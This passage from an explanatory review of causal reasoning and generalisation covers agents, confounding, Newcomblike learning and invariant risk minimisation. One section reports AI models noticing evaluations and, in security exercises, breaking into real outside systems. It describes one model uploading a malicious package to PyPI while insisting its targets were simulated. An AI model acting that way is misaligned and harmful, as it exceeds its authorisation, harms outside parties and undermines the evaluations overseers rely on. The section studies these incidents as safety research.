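| The edits still work on impossible boards | The effect extends beyond the training data | Whether it extends to other tasks and changes |

Even decoding needs a standard of comparison, because a probe may succeed by using something simple about the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the variable, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input does:

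share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 under a distribution shift because the new data contained less information about the variable, not because the network had stopped representing it. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the score was 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the shift and 82% after it. Garg also re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on Othello, using a floor based on the input text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the input text largely explained the results behind others.

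An edit that changes the output is stronger evidence, but it shows that the edited part is sufficient to produce the change, not that it is necessary, as the late-game shortcut in Othello-GPT illustrates. A claim that the network would have produced a different move in a particular game without a certain component is a counterfactual, so it requires an assumption about what else in the network stays the same.

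Papers often blur these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. They classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure does not mean that half the findings are wrong.

Testing a model in new conditions can show whether it learned the mechanism or a close imitation, provided the two would produce different predictions in those conditions. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, six video models learned to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling, using a training objective that didn't refer to physics. The researchers then halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through, which never happened in training. The best model, Wan, followed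 the true motion accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

A subtler test used the fact that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. Its period is 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees. The effects that cause this difference accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, so a model could have ignored them and still predicted the videos almost as well. Five of the six models nevertheless reproduced the longer period after seeing two seconds of a true swing.

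When the researchers gave the models only a single frame of a lamp released from rest, only one model still passed, in three of four runs. Another model showed the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees. That model could reproduce the law but could not always infer the lamp's state from the picture. Failure in a new situation therefore does not prove that a model lacks the mechanism, and testing only single frames would have led to the wrong conclusion.

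### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

An observer can often see only what an agent does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much this reveals about what the agent will do after its environment changes. They assume that the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. They call such an agent grounded. They also assume that the observer has unlimited data from that environment.

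In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether patients do well. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is naturally high, half do well on A and all do well on B. Now every patient will also take a drug that sets blood pressure to that same high level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

Two causal models fit all the data from the original environment but give opposite answers:

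| Share of patients who do well once the drug fixes blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| According to one model | 20% | 80% |
| According to the other | 80% | 40% |

The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already high, so the observer knows how they will do. They contribute 20 percentage points to A's success rate and 40 to B's. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond with high blood pressure, so they could add anything from 0 to 60 points to either rate. Treatment A could therefore help between 20% and 80% of patients, and B between 40% and 100%. B could be up to 80 points better than A or up to 40 points worse, so the observer can't tell which treatment is better.

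The prediction becomes possible if the new situation was common enough in the old data. Suppose a share *q* of patients had naturally high blood pressure, and the treatments had the same success rates among them. B would then help at least *q* of all patients, and A would help at most 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*), so B is certain to be better if *q* is more than two thirds. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind, and show that whenever it does not hold, some model that fits the data would lead the agent to choose differently.

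The observer can infer even less when the assumptions are less exact. If the agent's beliefs about its original environment may be slightly wrong, with probabilities off by up to 0.1 in total, the agent could believe that B is about 55 points worse than A, instead of 40. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, he cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour he has seen. Past behaviour also isn't enough to tell whether the agent believes its decisions are counterfactually fair, meaning that a patient would have done equally well had he belonged to a different group.

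This is consistent with the theorem that an observer can reconstruct a robust agent's causal model. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's decisions under every relevant intervention, whereas here she knows them from one environment. Bellot and colleagues also prove that data from further environments narrow the range of possible predictions. The reconstructed model does not have to exist inside the agent in either case.

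## Whether an agent can tell which context it is in

An agent in a new environment has a similar problem to the observer who tried to predict the medical AI. Its experience fits several explanations of how the world works, and the right action depends on which one is true. Nayebi's theorem about regimes implies that an agent with low enough regret must keep track of its context, but an agent that relies on correlations can lose track of it in two ways. Several rules may have fitted its training data equally well but prescribe different actions once the agent is in use. Or the agent may have learned by imitating an expert who knew the context, and may then treat its own actions as evidence about the context, as if the expert had chosen them.

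### Rules that come apart after training

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. With enough practice, the robot can read every map in its training zoos perfectly. Following the map is then the best policy in all of them, and a standard algorithm will learn it. But if the robot reads only 90% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo to look through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

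The map shows exactly where the otters are, so this task has no hidden state in the usual sense. But the robot does not know the rule for reading new maps, because many rules that agree on the training maps disagree on the next one. The otters' location is therefore as uncertain to the robot as if the map had left it out. Limited training has turned a fully observed task into a partly observed one, in which the hidden variable is which of the environments that fit the training experience is the true one.

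Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, since the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. Let D be the training experience and M a possible environment. Bayes' rule turns a prior over environments into P(M | D). Each episode begins with a random draw of one environment from this distribution. The agent sees the ordinary state of that environment but not which environment it is. The expected total reward of a policy π is then

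J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) × J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is its expected total reward in M. If the prior is right, J(π) equals the reward one should expect from the policy in actual use. An agent that wants to generalise well should therefore maximise this average, and the best policy for the training environments may not do so.

In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a photograph. It lost one point for each wrong guess and could guess up to 20 times. A standard algorithm, trained on 10,000 photographs, learned to give one fixed answer to each. If that answer was wrong for a new photograph, the agent repeated it until the episode ended. Two variants did equally well in training but better on new photographs. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

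Suppose that an agent's training makes a new photograph 70% likely to show a shirt, 20% a coat and 10% a dress. The policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 6.0 |
| Guess at random each time, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.6 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.4 |

The best fixed probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the agent's beliefs, which gives 52%, 28% and 20%. Ruling out each label after it proves wrong works better still, because each wrong guess is evidence about the hidden context. In general, the best policy in an epistemic POMDP needs memory of the episode so far, even if the original task needed none.

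The best choice for an uncertain agent can also be an action that is not the best one in any environment. Suppose that two environments are equally likely. Action A gains 1 point in the first and loses 2 in the second, action B does the reverse, and action C scores 0 in both. A or B is the best action in each environment, but both have an expected value of −0.5, so an agent that gets only one try should choose C. An action can also be a bad choice even if it is the best one in almost every environment. If it gains 1 point with a probability of 99% and loses 200 otherwise, its expected value is −1.01.

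### An ensemble that disagrees

Computing P(M | D) is infeasible for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with four policies. They trained each policy on its own random resample of the training levels, in which some levels appeared more than once and others not at all. Training rewarded each policy for its performance on its own levels and penalized it for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy is formed by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1.

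If three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time. A plain average would go left 70% of the time. The combined policy can thus give an action substantial probability even if only one policy favors it, so the agent explores where its policies disagree and acts decisively where they agree.

The researchers tested this method, called LEEP, on four games from Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish the two scored about the same, though LEEP varied less between runs. When the agents trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to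 below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

Using four networks accounts for only part of the gain. In Maze and Heist, an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but did worse than LEEP, and a version that averaged the four policies also did worse than LEEP. The researchers picked games in which earlier agents did much worse on new levels than on training levels, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

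Resampling also has a limit with spurious correlates. In CoinRun, the coin always lay beside the end wall, so it would lie there in every resample too. All four policies could learn to run to the wall, and their agreement would make the combined policy confident. They might learn different rules because they start from different random weights, but the method doesn't ensure this. An agent that took both possible goals into account, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, would touch the coin on its way to the wall.

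### A frog in the box

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, examine the other way an agent can lose track of its context. Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. In their version the expert never errs, but they note that the problem also arises when chance plays a part. Adding chance makes it possible to follow the error over several attempts.

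Suppose there are two boxes, each equally likely to be the right one, and the right box stays the same throughout. The right box yields a prize 80% of the time and a frog otherwise, while the wrong box yields a prize 20% of the time. An expert knows which box is right and opens it 90% of the time. A model learns from records of which boxes she opened and what she found, but the records omit what she knew. The model then has to choose a box without that information.

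It opens box 1 and finds a frog. Since the model had no information when it chose, only the frog is evidence about the boxes:

P(box 1 is right | do(open box 1), frog) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

A model that treats its own action like any other recorded event also multiplies by the probability that the expert would have opened box 1:

P(box 1 is right | open box 1, frog) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

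The failure has therefore made the model more confident in box 1. In terms of odds, the act of opening box 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, and the frog divides them by only four. If the model opens box 1 again and finds another frog, the odds rise by the same factor of 9/4:

| Frogs found in box 1 | Correct belief in box 1 | Belief of a model that conditions on its own actions | Chance of opening box 1 next, with the correct belief | Chance of opening it next, with the deluded belief |
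|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 26% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 15% | 77% |

The last two columns assume that the model opens each box as often as the expert would, given its belief.

This is self-delusion, although the model has made no mistake about the records. In 1,000 episodes, the expert opens box 1 in 500 on average, and it is the right box in 450 of those. She finds a frog in 90 of those 450 and in 40 of the other 50, so box 1 is right in 90 of the 130 cases with a frog, or 69%. If the model chose by coin toss, it would also open box 1 in about 500 of 1,000 episodes, but box 1 would be right in only 250 of them. It would find a frog in 50 of those 250 and in 200 of the other 250, so box 1 would be right in 20% of the cases with a frog. The percentages differ because what the expert knew confounds her choice and its result but has no influence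 on the model's choice.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, or arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picked the best arm 60% of the time. A loss should lower the odds that the chosen arm is the best one. But if a model conditions on its own choices, choosing an arm and losing doubles those odds relative to any given alternative. In one run of 20 rounds, such a model chose the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five times. In another run it mostly repeated a different wrong arm, and in a third it found the best one. In three runs that treated past choices as interventions, the model tried more arms early on and had largely settled on the best by the end. These six runs illustrate the error but are too few to show how often it occurs.

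The harm from the error depends on what the agent can observe. If the right box yielded a prize 95% of the time and the wrong one 5%, a single frog would lower the deluded belief to 0.32. That is still far above the correct 0.05, but the model would now learn from its failures. If an observation identifies the context completely, the error disappears, because the agent's own action then adds no information about the context.

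### What training on the model's own actions corrects

The remedy is to treat each past action as an intervention and each past observation as evidence. Ortega and colleagues express the difference in two formulas, where θ is the context, *a* the action and *o* the observation:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The correction removes only the factor P(a | θ). The model can then sample a context from its corrected beliefs and act as the expert would in that context. This procedure is called Thompson sampling, and under broad conditions the resulting policy converges to the expert's.

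As with the clinic's records, the right calculation depends on the direction of causation. If somebody placed the prize after seeing which box the agent picked, the choice would affect where the prize is, and an agent that ignored this would be wrong.

A model that has learned only to predict the next event in a record cannot simply delete a factor. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action, which is added to the history. The expert, who knows the context, reveals what she would have done, and the training penalises the model if it gave her action a low probability. Because the model chose its actions without knowing the context, they carry no extra information about it, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence of the context.

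In DAgger, an older method, an expert also corrects the learner's own attempts. It is meant to show the learner how to act in situations the expert's demonstrations never reach, so it becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion, however, persists even if the learner predicts the expert perfectly.

Recordings cannot replace the expert here. If the expert opened box 2 in a recording but the model would have opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after that choice. Splicing in another recording that begins with box 1 doesn't help, because the right box was probably different in that episode. Even recordings of every possible sequence of events would not solve this problem. The learner needs some assumption about the hidden context, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to build one into this kind of training.

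Reinforcement learning can also correct the error. An agent that opens boxes and receives rewards will observe the 20% rate directly, and can learn to switch after finding a frog. It learns what its own actions are evidence of in the situations it has practised. However, it still cannot tell which context it is in before it opens the first box, and it cannot distinguish between two rules that earned the same rewards throughout training.

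Training a model on its own actions makes the problem worse if the model treats them as further expert demonstrations. Ortega and colleagues describe a language model whose output ends up in the web text it later trains on, which would confirm its delusions. They also imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts his correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then offers cheeseburgers again. Conversation is difficult because the same sentence is evidence about the menu if the customer wrote it but not if the model did, so the model needs to learn to interpret each word differently depending on who wrote it.

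### When an inclination is evidence

If the hidden context influences what an agent is inclined to do, the agent can learn something about the context from that inclination before it acts. But a model that picks a box by coin toss learns nothing about the prize from its pick, because the toss has no connection to the prize.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) construct such a case in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. A casino has two slot machines that respond to whether a gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. These two facts also determine which machine the gambler is drawn to, and the casino has set the payouts to exploit this. Each of the four situations is equally common:

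| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler is drawn to | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |
| Machine 1 pays out | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Machine 2 pays out | 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random finds that each machine pays out 30% of the time. The experiment correctly measures the average effect of playing each machine and suggests that the choice of machine doesn't matter.

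But a gambler who is drawn to machine 1 must be in the first or the last situation, where machine 2 pays out 50% or 40% of the time. She will therefore win 45% of the time if she plays machine 2 instead. The same is true of a gambler who is drawn to machine 2 and plays machine 1. Neither has to know anything about the lights or the effects of drink. The rule is to choose the action *a* that maximises

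E[Yₐ | inclined towards x],

where Yₐ is the payout that would result from playing machine *a*. This is a counterfactual quantity if *a* differs from x, but an agent can still learn it by experiment if it notes its inclination each time and only then randomises its choice. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues call this counterfactual randomisation. An ordinary bandit algorithm keeps one average for each machine, so it can't do better than 30%. Here an agent needs an average for each combination of inclination and machine.

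The clinic is a less contrived example. Suppose its system cannot see severity but can see whether the doctor intended to treat the patient. Of the patients the doctor intended to treat, 90% are severe, and treating them gives an expected utility of 0.535, compared with 0.45 without treatment. For the other patients, treatment gives 0.815 and no treatment gives 0.85. The system should therefore follow the doctor's intention in both cases. This yields 0.6925 on average, compared with 0.675 for treating everyone and 0.70 for a system that sees severity.

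Neither example involves self-delusion, because the inclination arises from the hidden context and the agent treats only its final choice as an intervention. A neural network's inclination depends on its inputs and on random numbers, so it contains no information about the context beyond what is in the inputs. An inclination becomes useful when the part of a system that makes the final choice has less information than the part, or the person, that formed the inclination.

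### When the environment predicts the policy

In the casino, the context affects the inclination. The problem is harder if the agent's policy affects the context. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. "Newcomblike" refers to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

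In Bell and colleagues' setting, what happens next can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on its action. Suppose that the predictor runs a copy of the policy once and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. If the policy takes one box with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*, whichever action the agent itself then takes. The average rewards are:

| Probability of taking one box | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Average overall |
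|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the average reward of each action and shift towards the action with the higher estimate. In every row, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better, so such a learner takes both more often. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty more often, until the learner gets $1,000 each time. A policy that always took only the opaque box would earn $1 million each time.

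Bell and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose every action is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box earns the highest reward here but is not ratifiable, so the learner cannot converge to it. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments a learner normally cannot converge to it, so the learner's policy never settles.

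The remedy for self-delusion does not help with this. In a causal graph of the problem, the policy has arrows to both the prediction and the action. Intervening on the action removes the arrow from the policy to the action, which disconnects the action from the context. Intervening on the policy keeps that connection. An agent that compares actions will therefore take both boxes, while one that compares whole policies will take one.

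Philosophers disagree about which agent is rational. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and taking the other box as well adds $1,000 either way. Their opponents point out that agents who take one box leave with far more money. In Bell and colleagues' setting, an optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward. Taking one box is better by that standard, but this doesn't settle what an agent should do once the boxes are in front of it.

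The agent still needs to know which kind of environment it is in. It should discard its own action as evidence about the context if nothing predicts its policy, as in the frog case, but if something does, discarding that evidence can make it lose nearly all of its reward. It could not learn the difference from records of a single fixed policy, because the probability that the box is full would never change. A learner whose policy changes during training could notice that its overall reward fell from $900,100 to $100,900 as it took both boxes more often, but an algorithm that compares only each action's average reward ignores this.

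### Test or real use

Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in real use, so it matters whether the model can tell the two apart and whether it acts differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute examines models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor these systems are weakening, and includes results on what models infer about their surroundings. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

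These suspicions were correct, but they don't show that the models can tell tests from real use. If Mythos 5.2 had the same suspicion in 96% of its real tasks, the suspicion would not help it tell the two apart. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 to see whether treating a situation as a test affected its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that the figure doesn't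 measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

The opposite error, mistaking real use for a test, has had consequences outside the laboratory. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were given a fictional scenario and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

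In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and it treated the security scanners that installed its package as part of the exercise.

To find out whether the model could have recognised the truth, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. It did the same for an unreleased research model that had broken into systems belonging to outside parties:

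| Share of evidence that the model took as a sign of real systems | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| During the incident | 1% | 31% |
| Shown separately, without the earlier events | 79% | 66% |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the research model's figures cover only the period when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real. Both models could often recognise signs of a real system, but usually didn't while working on their task. In the boxes case, by contrast, the agent starts with no evidence about the context.

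Recognising the context did not reliably change what Mythos 5 did, either. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added evidence that the systems were real, and let it continue. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to carry out the upload.

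At one point Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% when asked why it was continuing. Even a 1% chance may be too high to justify an attack. As in the earlier calculation, an action that gains 1 point in an exercise but loses 200 if the target is real has a negative expected value at that probability. An agent that acts only on the most likely context ignores the possible loss.

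For Claude Opus 4.7, the important uncertainty was whether it had permission. It found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years did not change how often the model accessed the site. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Testing only whether the model could recognise a real system would have missed the reason for its behaviour.

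Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause. The model's earlier actions seemed to affect what it did next. A reminder to stay within the task made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue a course of action once it has begun, and does not attribute the behavior to self-delusion. Readings of the model's internal states weakly suggested that it had doubts it did not write down, but the tools that produced those readings can also produce made-up explanations.

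AISI found similar behaviour when it recreated a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a security test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

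The same uncertainty makes it hard to test whether newer models have improved. In simulated versions of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation. Their behaviour may therefore show how they treat a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count harmful actions in such tests as important evidence of misalignment, because a model can give the same justification when its targets are real.

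## Whether causal structure improves decisions when conditions change

An agent that cannot tell which context it is in may still choose well if it relies only on relationships that hold in every context. Causes seem to provide such relationships. If a change doesn't affect the mechanism that produces an outcome, the probability of the outcome given its direct causes stays the same, while its correlations with other variables may weaken or reverse. A model that relies on causes should therefore keep working after the change. Most tests of this claim have measured predictions, and only a few recent ones have measured decisions.

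### A classifier that is best in every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training method that does not need a list of causes, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their best-known example, handwritten digits are coloured red or green, and the model has to predict a label that depends on whether the digit is below 5. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the example, gives the exact rates. A quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so reading every digit perfectly gives 75% accuracy. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

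Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training images. Colour gives the right answer for 85% of them and shape for 75%, so even a model that recognises every digit should rely on colour when the two conflict. It will then be right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, divides the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the image, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from those features. Let Rₑ be the error in environment e. The method looks for the Φ and w that

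minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every training environment.

If Φ extracts colour, the best classifier w gives 80% confidence to the label indicated by colour in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single w is best in both. If Φ extracts only shape, 75% confidence is best in both environments. The condition therefore rules out colour, and the ideal solution is right 75% of the time on both the training and test data.

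Checking this condition would mean finding the best classifier again for every candidate Φ. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A slope of zero means that slightly rescaling the model's output would not reduce the error in that environment.

Two environments are enough here because there is only one misleading feature. Suppose each image instead has two coloured marks. Mark A matches the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, while mark B independently matches it 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. The number of red marks has the same relationship with the label in both environments. A model that uses the marks when they agree and the digit when they differ is right 91.5% of the time in each, so IRM would select it over a model that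 uses shape alone. If each mark later matched the label only 10% of the time, the model would be right 14.5% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2020 that this problem is general. With linear models, IRM can rely on spurious features unless the training environments outnumber those features. With nonlinear models, a solution can nearly satisfy the condition in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on most data from other environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 also failed on a version of the digits test in which colour, instead of shape, had the stable relationship with the label.

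In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, compared it with other methods on DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks. No method designed for new environments systematically beat ordinary training, according to *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024).

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was still the case. Ensembles, which combine several networks or average one network's weights during training, did beat ordinary training by a wide margin, but they use no causal structure. Vuong and colleagues blame the assumptions behind the other methods. The proofs require many diverse environments, and nobody can verify that a handful is diverse enough. Forcing a representation to look the same in every training environment can also remove information the model would need in a new one.

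### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the underlying claim more directly, by choosing which features a model could use. They took 16 prediction tasks based on tables of real data, such as predicting whether someone has diabetes, votes or dies in hospital. The cases in each table fell into natural groups, so Nastl and Hardt could train models on some groups and test them on others. In the diabetes task, they grouped people by race.

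They used published research to sort the features by their relationship with the outcome. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four are clearly causes: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, may affect diabetes, and diabetes may also affect many of them. Six, including high blood pressure, are probably effects of the disease.

The researchers trained 42,000 models for the main comparison, ranging from decision trees to neural networks. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature predicted best, within the margin of error, both for groups like those in training and for new groups. Models that used the clear and possible causes came next, and models that used only the clear causes came last. In seven tasks, the models that used only the clear causes did little more than predict the more common outcome.

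Using only clear causes also did not make accuracy more stable. In seven tasks, models with every feature lost significantly less accuracy from old to new groups than models with only clear causes. The one apparent exception was hospital mortality, where models with only the clear causes (five of 7,491 features) always predicted the more common outcome.

Five tasks included likely effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causes improved predictions for new groups in all five. IRM and four related methods need several training groups, so they could run on only eight tasks. They did no better than ordinary models with the wider set of causes. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Only a few significantly beat the full set, all in a task about whether students would answer a question correctly. Those few all left out the skill the question tested, which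 is clearly a cause.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features Nastl and Hardt chose as causes were not stable. In the income task, for example, the relationship between income and both birthplace and race changed considerably between groups, while the relationship between income and many non-causes barely changed. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or missed hidden confounders.

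This reply defends the theory, which guarantees stability only if a model includes all the direct causes. But it also shows how rarely real data meet that condition. Anyone applying the theory would probably choose features much as Nastl and Hardt did. Effects can also vary by place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

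Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal model wins. The outcome is

y = *a*x + s(**b** · **r**) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, **r** is a set of other features, and s is 1 in training. Suppose that the noise has a variance of 1, **b** · **r** has a variance of v, and x and **r** are uncorrelated. If s stays at 1, a model with all the features has an error of 1 and a model with only x has an error of 1 + v. If s changes to −1, the full model is wrong by twice the contribution of **r**, so its error is 1 + 4v, while the other model's error is still 1 + v. But an equation that generates y from **r** makes **r** a cause whose effect has reversed. The simulation therefore shows that unstable features are dangerous, whether or not they are causes.

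### The cost of leaving out a symptom

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which one can calculate what leaving out non-causes costs. A model predicts a measure of skin cancer, Y, from two causes and two symptoms:

Y = genetic risk + sun exposure + U

symptom A = Y + V₁ + t

symptom B = Y + V₂.

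U, V₁ and V₂ are independent noise terms with a variance of 1. The value of t is zero in the original population but may be different in a new one, for example because symptom A looks different on darker skin. The levels of genetic risk and sun exposure may also change, but this does not harm a model that includes both.

A model with only the causes cannot predict U, so its mean squared error is 1. Each symptom is a noisy reading of U. Adding symptom B reduces the error to 1/2, and adding symptom A as well reduces it to 1/3. The full model gives symptom A a weight of 1/3, so shifting symptom A by t moves the predictions by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the error.

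| Error of a model that uses | No shift | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and symptom B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model that uses only the causes outperforms the full model once t exceeds about 2.45, but it never outperforms the model that also keeps symptom B, because leaving out every non-cause discards a stable symptom along with the unstable one.

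The training data may not show which symptom is stable. If the data come from two populations that differ only in genetic risk, the full model works equally well in both, so IRM drops nothing and returns the same model as ordinary training.

A few labelled cases from the new population can help in choosing between two models. Kostin and colleagues prove that, beyond a minimum that depends on the number of features, the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in the models' errors. After a large shift, a handful of cases can be enough to identify the unstable model. If the difference is too small for the number of cases available, no method can reliably pick the better model, but the wrong choice then adds little error. In their simulations, four cases were too few after a medium shift, and eight gave much better results.

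A causal model may also have less to relearn. Suppose X causes Y and each has 20 possible values. If only the distribution of X changes, a model with the arrow from X to Y has to update 20 parameters, while a model with the arrow reversed has to update 420. Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the true causal model always adapts fastest. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) confirmed that it has the advantage when the cause changes. But when they intervened on the effect, the reversed model adapted faster in one set of simulations, and neither model had a consistent advantage in another.

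### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A model that predicts well in a new place may still be a bad guide to what to change. In the skin cancer example, the best predictor in the original population is

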